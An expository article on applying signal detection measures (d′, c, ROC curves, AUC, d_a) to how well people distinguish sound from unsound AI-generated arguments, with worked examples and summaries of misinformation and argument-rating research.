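# Signal-detection measures of how well people tell sound from unsound AI-generated arguments

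## Two kinds of error and the two numbers that describe them

People now read many arguments written by AI systems and have to decide whether the reasons are any good. A chatbot might list reasons for choosing one mortgage over another, doubting a news story or changing a law. Signal detection theory is a set of statistical methods for measuring such decisions. It began in radar engineering, psychologists adopted it in the 1950s, and it has since spread to medicine, the study of juries and research on misinformation. It measures how well a person can tell good items from bad ones separately from how readily that person says yes to any item, whereas an ordinary score mixes the two.

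This separation matters to anyone who wants to protect readers from bad arguments. The protection is usually a *safeguard*, which is a warning, lesson, prompt or interface change meant to keep users judging AI arguments for themselves. A safeguard may make people better judges, or it may just make them reject more arguments of every kind, good ones included. A careless test can't distinguish these two results.

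A *sound argument* is one that deserves acceptance. Logicians use the word strictly, for an argument whose premises are true and whose conclusion follows from them. Experimenters can seldom apply that test to ordinary prose, so they set a standard in advance and count any argument that meets it as sound. How far to trust such standards is a separate question. An argument that fails the standard is unsound, even if its conclusion is true. For example, "This vaccine is safe, because a famous actor took it" is unsound whether or not the vaccine is safe.

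When a reader accepts or rejects each argument in a mix of sound and unsound AI arguments, every verdict falls into one of four categories.

| | The reader accepts | The reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | hit | miss |
| Unsound argument | false alarm | correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of sound arguments that the reader accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of unsound arguments that the reader accepts. The term "false alarm" makes more sense in radar, where an operator who mistakes noise for a signal raises the alarm for nothing. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F together give the rates of all four outcomes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms for AI recommendations in general, where following correct advice is a hit and following incorrect advice is a false alarm.

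A real change in a single rate can have more than one explanation. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that people labelled about 91% of the original fallacious arguments as fallacious, and about 86% of the versions that language models had reworded in emotional terms, with loaded words, imagery or storytelling. The rewording may have made the flaws harder to see, or it may have made readers more willing to accept any argument. Choosing between these explanations would also require knowing how the same readers judged good arguments.

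### Why resisting more bad arguments proves little

Measuring how well people tell sound AI arguments from unsound ones requires both H, the proportion of sound arguments they accept, and F, the proportion of unsound arguments they accept. Suppose an experimenter shows people only unsound arguments, warns half of them beforehand, and finds that the warned half accept fewer. The warning may have sharpened their judgment, or it may have made them more likely to reject any AI argument, sound or unsound. Someone who rejected every AI argument would have an F of zero without distinguishing between the two kinds at all. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because it doesn't measure H.

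The entry on signal detection in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the opposite case. A participant studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and claims to recognise every one. The participant scores 100%, but so would someone with complete amnesia who always said yes. According to the entry, tests that include only one kind of item are still surprisingly common.

Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, make the same criticism of studies in which people rate only false headlines. In such a study, a person who distrusts all news looks like a person who is good at spotting fakes. They also note that true content is far more common than false content on social media, so a treatment that lowers belief in everything mostly affects true items and can do more harm than good. They recommend showing people both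 kinds, using the difference between belief in true items and belief in false ones as the main outcome, and then examining the effect on each separately. They accept that someone might want only to reduce belief in false items, whatever happens to belief in true ones. That aim is coherent but different from making people better judges, and they ask researchers to be explicit about which one they have.

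Training people to spot false claims can also make them doubt true ones. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) repeated an experiment on a game that teaches players the techniques of people who spread false news. The original experiment used 18 false tweets and only 3 true ones, and players believed the false ones less after the game. Four student teams, with 353 participants in total, used 24 false tweets and 8 true ones and found the same drop. But belief in the true tweets fell almost as far, with a standardised effect of 0.51 against 0.58 for the false ones. Judged only by belief in the false tweets, the game had worked in all four replications. The same problem may also apply to defences against AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short warning cut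 a chatbot's effect on political attitudes by about half, but left to later work the task of making people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general.

### Felt strength and a cut-off

The problem came from radar, where an operator sees a blip and must decide whether it is an aircraft or noise. Any rule that catches more aircraft will also mistake more noise for aircraft. In an article on the use of signal detection theory in misinformation research, the John Templeton Foundation traces the field to a 1947 memorandum on radar detection that the mathematician Jess Marcum wrote for the RAND Corporation. During the 1950s, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan wrote mathematical papers about ideal detectors. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Spike Tanner applied their ideas to psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend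 on physical stimuli, and John Swets and David Green went on to develop a general theory of how people detect and distinguish sensory stimuli.

The psychological half of the idea is much older, dating to 1860, when Gustav Fechner proposed that random noise in the nervous system makes the same weight feel slightly different each time a person lifts it. As a result, the lighter of two weights will occasionally feel heavier. The Open Encyclopedia entry stresses that, on this view, people who make this mistake really do feel the lighter weight as heavier and are not guessing. Similarly, a reader may accept an unsound argument because it seemed stronger than some of the sound ones.

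Applied to arguments, the model has three parts. The first is how strong each argument feels to the reader, on a single scale from feeble to compelling. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in their widely used tutorial *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call this the decision variable and note that in most psychological tasks only the person doing the task can observe it. The second part is a pair of normal distributions, or bell curves, one for the felt strengths of sound arguments and one for those of unsound arguments. Felt strength varies within each group because arguments differ and the reader's attention changes. The two curves have the same width and overlap, but the sound curve lies further towards the compelling end. The third part is the reader's cut-off on the scale, and the reader accepts any argument whose felt strength passes it.

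H is then the share of the sound curve above the cut-off, and F is the share of the unsound curve above it. In Stanislaw and Todorov's illustration, the two means are two standard deviations apart and the cut-off is half a standard deviation above the lower mean, so about 93% of the signal items and 31% of the noise items pass it. Lowering the cut-off increases both shares and raising it reduces both, so moving it cannot produce more hits and fewer false alarms at once. That requires less overlap between the curves, which means the person has to get better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

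People may not judge arguments this way. A reader who spots a flat contradiction may reject the argument without weighing its strength, and in some rival theories, chiefly of memory, the inner signal is all or nothing and people guess when it fails to occur. The usual reply is that people can report being certain, fairly sure, or only just inclined to agree, as one would expect if the underlying signal came in degrees. For arguments, the model is probably best treated as a useful simplification whose assumptions researchers can partly check.

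### Computing d′ and c

Two formulas turn H and F into the quantities of interest:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion to the point on a normal curve below which that proportion of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half of the area lies below the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. Values of z are positive for proportions above one half and negative for those below. Spreadsheets can do this conversion, for example with NORM.S.INV in Excel.

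To derive the formulas, suppose the unsound curve has its mean at 0 and the sound curve at d′, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is at k. A share F of the unsound curve lies above k. Because the curve is symmetrical, the same share lies below −k, so z(F) = −k. The sound curve is d′ higher, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting gives z(H) − z(F) = d′, which measures discernment, the ability to tell sound from unsound arguments, regardless of where the reader put the cut-off. Multiplying the sum z(H) + z(F) by −½ gives k − d′/2, the distance from the cut-off to the point midway between the two curves.

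The sensitivity, d′, is the gap between the curves in standard deviations. A value of 0 means that sound and unsound arguments feel the same to the reader. The criterion, c, is 0 when the cut-off lies at the midpoint, where the reader rejects sound arguments at the same rate as they accept unsound ones. Positive values mean a tendency to reject, and negative values a tendency to accept. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, applies the formulas to judgments of real and fake news. To illustrate the range, it gives a d′ of 4.65 for a person with H = 0.99 and F = 0.01, and a c of −2.33 for a person who says "real" to 99% of both kinds.

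The Open Encyclopedia entry leaves the minus sign out of its calculation of c, so the c values in its tables of sample participants have their signs reversed. Its discussion of a participant who says yes too easily, however, follows the usual convention.

The formulas have two limits. First, if a reader accepts every sound argument or rejects every unsound one, z has no finite value and neither measure can be calculated. The usual correction replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of arguments of that kind, so 25 acceptances out of 25 count as 0.98. This is acceptable for a few readers in a large study, but if many readers need it, that suggests the task is too easy or too short. Second, d′ is independent of the cut-off only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width the more doubtful assumption. Experimenters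 cannot test it with accept-or-reject answers alone. They need people to rate the arguments, which lets them plot a ROC curve, the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves from strict to lax.

### One reader, two safeguards

A reader who judges 100 sound and 100 unsound AI arguments with no safeguard might accept 80 of the sound ones and 50 of the unsound ones. The hit rate H is then 0.80 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.50. Since z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.50) = 0, the sensitivity d′ is 0.84 and the criterion c is −0.42. This reader has moderate discernment and leans towards acceptance.

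Suppose the same reader now uses two safeguards in turn. Safeguard A might be a banner with a general warning that AI arguments can mislead. Safeguard B might be a tool that lists each argument's premises so the reader can check them one by one. The numbers below are invented, and the point would be the same if the two results were swapped.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
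| No safeguard | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | −0.42 | 130 |
| Safeguard A | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 132 |
| Safeguard B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 150 |

(The hit rate under A is 0.6245 before rounding. Anyone who starts from 0.62 exactly will get 0.83 and 0.11.)

Both safeguards stop 20 of the 50 bad arguments that the reader used to accept, so a study that used only unsound arguments would show no difference between them. But under A the reader becomes stricter with all arguments and also rejects about 18 good ones that he or she used to accept, so d′ stays at 0.84. Under B the reader still accepts all 80 good arguments and d′ rises to 1.37, which means that only B improves discernment.

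Changes like A's occur in other fields. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work on juries in which different definitions of reasonable doubt changed how willing people were to convict but not how well they could tell guilty from innocent defendants. Showing a change like B's also requires evidence about the good items. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected such evidence in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, where they briefed people on the persuasion strategies common in false claims. Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 on a seven-point scale in all five groups, including the group with no briefing, so the briefings had not made people more doubtful of true claims. It is less clear whether discernment rose, because the gain over all claims was not statistically significant.

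The last column of the table is a less reliable guide than d′ and c, though here it does put B well ahead. The reader under A gained two correct verdicts only because the cut-off now lies nearer the midpoint; discernment did not improve. The distortion can be larger. The Open Encyclopedia entry compares a person who gets 84% right with another who gets 74% right. Both have a d′ of about 2, but the second says yes too often. Very different behaviour can also produce similar accuracy. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models recognise when a request calls for an outside tool. Two of the models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it for most requests, many of which did not need it.

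B also changes c, from −0.42 to −0.16, even though the reader's cut-off need not have moved. Suppose the cut-off and the unsound curve's mean are both at 0 on the strength scale, and the sound curve's mean is at 0.84. If B only makes unsound arguments feel weaker, so that their mean drops to −0.52, F falls to 0.30 and H stays at 0.80, as in the table. The cut-off is still at 0, but c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which drops from 0.42 to 0.16. A study therefore has to report both numbers, because d′ alone doesn't show A's effect on the reader, and someone using c alone would wrongly conclude that B, like A, had made the reader stricter.

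A higher c need not mean that a reader has decided to demand more, as Witt, Taylor and colleagues argue in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated people judging whether lines were long or short in the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrow-like tails at the ends make a line look longer or shorter than it is. The simulated observers' cut-off was fixed and only the apparent length of the lines changed, yet the illusion changed c and left d′ the same. The effect of safeguard A is ambiguous in the same way. The warned reader's cut-off may have risen by 0.52, or it may have stayed the same while every argument, sound or not, came to feel 0.52 weaker because a machine wrote it. H and F are identical in the two cases. Discernment is unchanged in both, so the conclusion about A still holds, but the claim that A made people more careful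 would need other evidence.

Real people do not always accept AI advice too easily, as the invented reader does. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions about skin lesions, deepfakes, book reviews and other subjects. When people's own judgment differed from the AI's, they adopted correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected incorrect advice 80% of the time. That makes H = 0.34 and F = 0.20, which give a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly 0.63. These figures are rough because they come from averages over very different tasks, and they leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed. A one-word verdict on a mole also gives a person much less to judge than an argument does. Still, these people could barely tell good advice from bad, and they leaned heavily towards rejection, although the AI was right in more than half of the disagreements.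 A safeguard like A, which only raises c, would probably have led them to more wrong answers.

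## Rating scales, ROC curves and the trouble with difference scores

Few studies ask for a plain yes or no. Participants usually rate each item, perhaps from 1 ("not at all reliable") to 7 ("very reliable"), or on a slider from 0 to 100. The usual way to turn these ratings into a measure of discernment is a subtraction:

difference score = mean rating of good items − mean rating of bad items

Researchers often test a treatment by fitting a regression to the individual ratings and looking at the interaction between whether the item was true and whether the participant received the treatment, as Guay and colleagues describe. The interaction is the amount by which the treatment widened the gap between the mean ratings of true and false items. If a warning lowers every rating by half a point, the gap stays the same and the analysis correctly shows no gain in discernment.

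A difference score stays the same when people become stricter only if they lower all their ratings by the same amount. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show that they may not, and that the score can change a lot even when nobody becomes stricter.

### One standard deviation, three different scores

A reader who answers yes or no needs one cut-off on the scale of felt strength, while a reader who uses a 7-point scale needs six. An item below the lowest cut-off gets a 1, one between the lowest and the next gets a 2, and so on up to 7. People can put these cut-offs where they like. For example, when Higham moved from a Canadian university to a British one, he marked his first British essays by the Canadian standard, under which the average was about 70%. In Britain 70% is a first-class mark, so he re-marked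 them, aiming for an average of about 62%, though his opinion of the essays had not changed.

The paper's example uses true and false news items, but it works equally well for sound and unsound arguments. The true and false items form two normal curves of equal width whose means are always one standard deviation apart, so d′ stays at 1 and only the cut-offs move. The table gives the cut-offs in standard deviations above the mean of the false items, with values chosen to reproduce the published means.

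| How people use the scale | Six cut-offs | Mean, true | Mean, false | Difference score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven points | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4.499 | 3.501 | 0.997 | 0.743 |
| Mostly low ratings | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 | 2.748 | 1.564 | 1.184 | 0.724 |
| Mostly 1s and 7s | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 5.090 | 2.910 | 2.180 | 0.738 |

The difference score more than doubles between the first row and the third, but only because people in the third row prefer the ends of the scale. They are no better at telling true from false, and the area under the ROC curve, in the last column, hardly changes.

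A rating is 1 plus the number of cut-offs that the item passes, so the mean rating of the true items is 1 plus the sum of six hit rates (H), one for each cut-off. The mean for the false items is 1 plus the sum of six false-alarm rates (F). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the difference score, which is therefore the sum of H − F over the six cut-offs. H − F depends on where each cut-off lies. When d′ is 1, it is 0.383 for a cut-off midway between the curves, 0.341 half a standard deviation from there, 0.136 at one and a half, and 0.021 at two and a half. People who bunch their cut-offs near the middle therefore get larger difference scores than people with the same d′ who spread them widely. With a d′ of 1, a person could score anything from nearly 0 to about 2.30.

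Suppose the first row describes readers without a warning and the second row readers who saw one. Both groups tell true items from false ones equally well, but belief falls by 1.75 points for true items and by 1.94 for false ones. A researcher relying on the difference score would wrongly conclude that the warning improved discernment. The opposite error would occur if the warned readers had moved all six cut-offs in the first row up by the same distance, without squeezing them together, because the difference score would then have fallen.

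Higham and colleagues found this in real data on an inoculation game, where the difference score rose after play while the mean AUC was 0.82 before and 0.83 after. However, a later signal-detection reanalysis of 33 inoculation studies, which Stafford discusses in *Helping people spot misinformation*, did find better discernment.

The difference score does not measure an ability, but it does have a use. It is in the units of the scale, and someone who cares how strongly people profess false beliefs may reasonably treat the emphatic ratings in the third row as an outcome in their own right.

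### From ratings to an ROC curve

The alternative is to treat each point on the scale as a possible yes-or-no cut-off and calculate H and F for all of them. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, use this method. Start with the strictest rule and count only a 7 as acceptance. Then count 6 and 7, then 5 to 7, and continue until everything except a 1 counts. The readers in the first row of the previous table give these pairs:

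| Ratings that count as acceptance | H | F |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 6–7 | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| 5–7 | 0.500 | 0.159 |
| 4–7 | 0.841 | 0.500 |
| 3–7 | 0.977 | 0.841 |
| 2–7 | 0.999 | 0.977 |

The ROC curve plots H on the vertical axis against F on the horizontal, with one point for each cut-off and lines joining the points to each other and to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). If people cannot tell good items from bad, H equals F at every cut-off and the points lie on the diagonal. The better they can tell them apart, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner. Stricter cut-offs move the points along the curve towards the bottom left and laxer ones move them towards the top right, but the underlying curve does not change.

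The numbers on a rating scale affect the ROC curve only through their order. A scale from 0 to 6 gives the same curve as one from 1 to 7 if people put their cut-offs in the same places, and a slider from 0 to 100 just gives the curve more points.

The area under the curve, or AUC, sums up how far it bows. The simplest way to find it is to cut the area into vertical strips with straight tops, which are trapezoids, and add them up:

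AUC = ½ Σ (Hₖ₊₁ + Hₖ)(Fₖ₊₁ − Fₖ)

Here k indexes the points from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The strip between the third and fourth pairs in the table is 0.500 − 0.159 = 0.341 wide and has an average height of (0.500 + 0.841)/2 = 0.671, so its area is 0.229. The seven strips have a total area of 0.743.

The same strip shows what the area means. Its width, 0.341, is the share of unsound arguments rated exactly 4. Its average height is the share of sound arguments rated above 4, which is 0.500, plus half the share rated 4. Their product is the chance that a random unsound argument is rated 4 and a random sound one is rated higher, with a tie counting as half. Adding the strips covers every rating the unsound argument could get, so AUC is the chance that a random sound argument is rated higher than a random unsound one, with ties counted the same way. At 0.5, the ratings don't help tell the two kinds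 apart, and at 1, every sound argument is rated above every unsound one. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, AUC also equals the proportion of correct choices a person would make if they saw one argument of each kind side by side and had to pick the sound one.

This meaning connects AUC to d′. If the two curves are normal and equally wide, the felt strength of a random sound argument minus that of a random unsound one has a mean of d′ and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The chance that this difference is positive is

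AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. A d′ of 1 gives Φ(0.707), or about 0.76. For the invented reader of the previous section, whose d′ was 0.84 without a safeguard and with safeguard A, AUC is 0.72. Safeguard B raises it to 0.83.

All three AUCs in the first table fall short of 0.76 because a straight line between two points on a bowed curve runs beneath the curve. The underestimate is largest where there is a long gap between points. Strict readers produce such a gap because their points cluster in the bottom left corner, so the second row has the lowest value, 0.724. A warning that makes people very strict can therefore slightly lower a trapezoid AUC without changing discernment. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham accept the underestimate because the method is simple and assumes little. Fitting a smooth curve avoids most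 of the underestimate but requires an assumption about the shape of the two distributions.

Higham and colleagues point out that the difference scores in their example vary over a range more than 62 times as wide as the range of the AUCs, 1.183 against 0.019. This comparison exaggerates AUC's advantage, since a difference score on a 7-point scale can reach 6 while AUC can only vary between 0.5 and 1. A proportional comparison is fairer, and difference scores still vary far more. The largest difference score is 119% higher than the smallest, whereas the part of AUC above 0.5 varies by about 9%.

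Like d′, AUC needs a companion measure to show whether a safeguard has made people reject more. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham use an index written B″_D, which they calculate at each cut-off and then average:

B″_D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

It runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean a tendency to reject. In the three-row example, the average is 0 for the first and third rows and about 0.77 for the second. Together the two measures correctly describe the second group as having the same discernment and a much stronger tendency to reject.

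The same trouble affects studies with yes-or-no answers that use H − F, since H − F is one term of the difference score. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) explain the hidden assumption this brings to research on syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Equal values of H − F lie on a straight line parallel to the diagonal, so using the measure assumes a straight ROC, but in most fields the ROC is curved. Two sets of judgments on the same curve can therefore have different values of H − F when they differ only in how readily people accept arguments. Researchers then mistake this for a difference in reasoning ability. Collecting more data does not correct the error and makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

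### When one kind of argument varies more than the other

The formula linking AUC to d′ assumes, as d′ does, that the curves for sound and unsound arguments are equally wide. There is no strong reason to expect this. Unsound arguments, for instance, may range from obviously silly to very subtle, while sound ones all seem fairly good.

To see what goes wrong, let the unsound arguments have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the sound ones a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. With the cut-off at k, z(F) = −k as before, but z(H) = (μ − k)/σ. Substituting one into the other gives

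z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) z(F)

If researchers convert each H and F to z-values and plot those instead, the ROC curve becomes a straight line whose slope is the spread of the unsound arguments divided by the spread of the sound ones. A slope of 1 means equal spreads. With any other slope, z(H) − z(F), the usual d′, changes as the cut-off moves along the line.

Suppose μ is 1 and σ is 1.25, so that the slope is 0.8. A reader with the cut-off at 0 accepts 79% of the sound arguments and 50% of the unsound ones, and d′ is 0.80. If a warning moves the cut-off to 1 and changes nothing else, the reader accepts 50% of the sound arguments and 16% of the unsound ones, and d′ is 1.00. The warning appears to have improved the reader's judgment by a quarter. If the unsound arguments varied more than the sound ones, the slope would be above 1 and the bias would reverse, so a reader who became stricter would appear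 to have become a worse judge. Researchers cannot detect either mistake from yes-or-no answers, because these give only one point per condition and a line of any slope can pass through it.

Stanislaw and Todorov use invented ratings in which one person judges 50 signals and 25 noise items on a 6-point scale. The five possible cut-offs, from the laxest to the strictest, give d′ values of 1.86, 1.56, 0.96, 0.84 and 1.70. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute the differences to unequal spreads, and a program designed for such data estimates a slope of 1.28. Chance must also play some part, because the fitted line implies that d′ should fall steadily from about 1.65 to 0.95. The last value is high only because the person made no false alarms at that cut-off and the calculation used the standard correction for a rate of zero.

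The slope in the example also depends on how the line is fitted. An ordinary regression of z(H) on z(F) gives a slope of 0.99, which would suggest equal spreads. This method is biased here because it treats F as free of error, although both rates come from a limited number of answers.

Once the slope s and the intercept a of the line are known, a measure called d_a replaces d′:

d_a = a √(2/(1 + s²))

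The measure d_a is the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. When s is 1, it equals d′. In the example of the warned reader, d_a is 0.88 both before and after the warning, as it should be. For Stanislaw and Todorov's ratings, a single d_a of about 1.32 replaces five values. AUC for unequal spreads is Φ(d_a/√2), and the trapezoid version does not need the slope. AUC is therefore easier to use when researchers have ratings and are not interested in the spreads.

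The problem may be smaller than it looks for syllogisms. Earlier work had found lopsided ROC curves, a sign of unequal spreads, and some researchers concluded that yes-or-no studies were close to useless. Trippas and colleagues suspected that the lopsidedness came from pooling answers from different people and different syllogisms. They reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, using a model that allowed for those differences, and found no systematic lopsidedness. In their view, researchers can safely analyse syllogism studies without confidence ratings if they use suitable models. But syllogisms are short and similar to one another, while AI-written arguments vary in topic, length and kind of flaw. It would be risky to assume that the result carries over, and collecting ratings takes little effort.

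### Studies that record only a change of belief

In many studies of AI persuasion, participants rate how far they agree with a claim before and after reading or discussing arguments about it, but never judge whether the arguments are good. These ratings cannot produce an ROC curve if the arguments are all unsound, or if nobody has sorted the sound from the unsound, because there is then no hit rate. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had to leave one part of an inoculation study out of their reanalysis because the 885 people in it rated a single false headline and no true ones.

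If a study includes both sound and unsound arguments, the change in belief can replace the rating. For each size of change, H is the share of sound arguments that moved the reader at least that far towards their conclusion, and F is the same share for unsound arguments. The area under the resulting curve is the chance that a random sound argument moved someone further than a random unsound one, again with ties counting as half.

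An ROC curve built from difference scores measures how selectively people are persuaded, not how well they judge arguments. A reader who already agrees with a conclusion at 95 out of 100 can become only slightly more confident, however good the argument. Another may see that an argument is bad and still become more confident because it brought a better one to mind. Many people do not change their rating at all, which produces many ties and pushes the area under the curve towards 0.5. If each participant sees only one argument, researchers also have to pool answers from different people, some of whom change their minds much more easily than others. That variation widens the distributions for both sound and unsound arguments and makes the group look less discerning than its members are. A study can avoid most of these problems by also asking, after each argument, how good the reasons were.

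## Deciding which arguments are sound

Researchers must label every argument as sound or unsound before they can count hits and false alarms. If the labels are wrong, a high d′ may show only that readers make the same mistakes as the labeller. Researchers can use at least four standards for labelling, and an argument can meet one but fail the rest.

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Soundness in the logician's strict sense also requires true premises. A third standard considers only whether the conclusion is true. A fourth is *rated strength*, experts' score of how good a reason the argument gives for its conclusion. An argument can do well on one standard and poorly on another.

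| Argument | Valid | Strictly sound | True conclusion | Strong, to an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whales live in the sea, and some mammals live in the sea, so whales are mammals. | no | no | yes | no |
| All metals sink in water, and sodium is a metal, so sodium sinks in water. | yes | no | no | no |
| Thirty large trials found that this drug lowers blood pressure, so the next one will too. | no | no | very probably | yes |
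| Iron is a metal, so iron is a metal. | yes | yes | yes | no |

The whale argument is bad, but its conclusion is true. The sodium argument is valid and looks good because the metals most people handle sink, but sodium is less dense than water and floats.

A reader who accepts the sodium argument scores a hit if the standard is validity and a false alarm under the other three standards. Accepting the whale argument is a hit only if the standard is the truth of the conclusion, in which case the experiment measures whether people know that whales are mammals. Accepting the argument from drug trials is a false alarm under both of the logician's standards, although careful people reason about medicine this way. The circular argument about iron meets the first three standards but would persuade nobody who doubted its conclusion.

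A hit rate (H) of 0.80 can mean that a reader accepted 80% of the arguments whose conclusions follow from their premises, 80% of the true conclusions, or 80% of the arguments that experts thought strong, depending on how the study defines a sound argument. Readers also need to know which definition applies. Someone who rejects a valid argument that sodium sinks because they know it floats has answered sensibly, but an experimenter testing validity will record a miss.

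When the answer is known, the easiest way to judge an argument is by whether its conclusion is true, and this is somewhat related to the quality of the reasoning. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) had teams solve 17 problems with known answers and write down their reasons. Raters then saw two explanations for the same problem and picked the better justified one. When one team's answer was more accurate than the other's, novices picked that team's explanation 62.2% of the time and experts who taught or researched reasoning picked it 74.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the remaining disagreement is presumably rater error, but a team can also reason well and slip at the end, or reach the right answer for poor reasons. Labelling these explanations by their answers would therefore contradict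 the experts in about a quarter of such pairs.

### Rating the reasons when nobody can check the conclusion

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if nobody has an answer key or an agreed method for producing one, but people can still make progress by arguing. One example is whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, which no one can check the way a fact-checker checks a headline.

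Cooper and colleagues argue that on these questions an argument is easier to rate than a conclusion, particularly if the rater can see what the argument responds to. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it breaks down when utilities are infinite. His objection is sensible against a general defence but nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited the theory to finite cases, and a rater can see this without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. As evidence, they point out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet people on both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, which is why textbooks mostly teach arguments.

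The dataset contains positions, critiques of those positions, and expert ratings of each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the score describes |
|---|---|
| Centrality | how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | how far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | the share of the critique that is true |
| Clarity | how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
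| Dead weight | the share of the text that adds nothing to the case |
| Single issue | whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | how good the critique is, all things considered |

The overall score starts from strength multiplied by centrality, and raters adjust it for things like insight, errors and padding. A product of 0.25 means that someone who had found the position fully convincing should lose a quarter of their confidence in it. Raters often could not tell whether a critique was a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a major one. The product is much the same either way, so Cooper and colleagues compare raters on the product alone. Strength counts only reasons about the matter itself, so "most philosophers disagree" does not add to it.

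One position in the set is that a moral conclusion can be derived from plain facts, which many philosophers think is impossible. The argument has two premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, and both premises look like statements of fact.

Two of the critiques object that the argument does not get from "is" to "ought". The first critique's reason is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and reporting a moral belief is possible without making a moral claim. The other critique's reason is that the second premise contains the "ought". If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she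 thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a language model from Anthropic, gave the first critique 0.9.

Because the two critiques share a conclusion, a standard based on the truth of the conclusion would give them the same label. The larger dispute is also unsettled. Maitzen (1998), in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, discusses Toomas Karmo's argument that no derivation of an ethical conclusion from purely non-ethical premises can be sound in the strict sense. The raters did not have to settle that dispute to agree on which critique was better.

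Agreement is not always so close. Raters work without seeing each other's scores and discuss the case when the scores differ widely. A rater who has overlooked something may add a new rating, and the original stays on record. For one test, four people rated 52 critiques and two others rated some of them, then the group discussed them for seven or eight hours. They were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed. The discussion reduced nearly all the large disagreements to 0.3 or less, but three stayed large. One of these concerned the position that poverty does not reduce freedom, because only other people's interference can. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and suggests that the two are equally unfree. Overall scores ran from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling each rater found the comparison.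 Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments reduces subjectivity a good deal but does not remove it, and their evidence does not support a stronger claim.

In September 2025 the set held 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. By August 2026 it held 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings, according to Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, so for most of them the expert standard is one expert's judgment. The group scores language models as judges by correlating their overall ratings with the average expert's and multiplying by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. Because the human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal judge to score only about 85.

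### Judging by style

About half of the critiques in the 2025 version came from language models, and these were disproportionately weak. The long critiques that the researchers wrote were almost always strong. Raters did not see where a critique came from, but they could often guess. A judge could therefore do well by recognising the writing style. A reader could do the same in an experiment that mixed careful human arguments with sloppy machine ones, and their high d′ would be little evidence of how well they understood arguments.

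*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested for this problem in a language model, Qwen 3.6-27B, before and after training it on the expert ratings. Among critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or lower, the model initially gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the machine-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it scored none of them that high.

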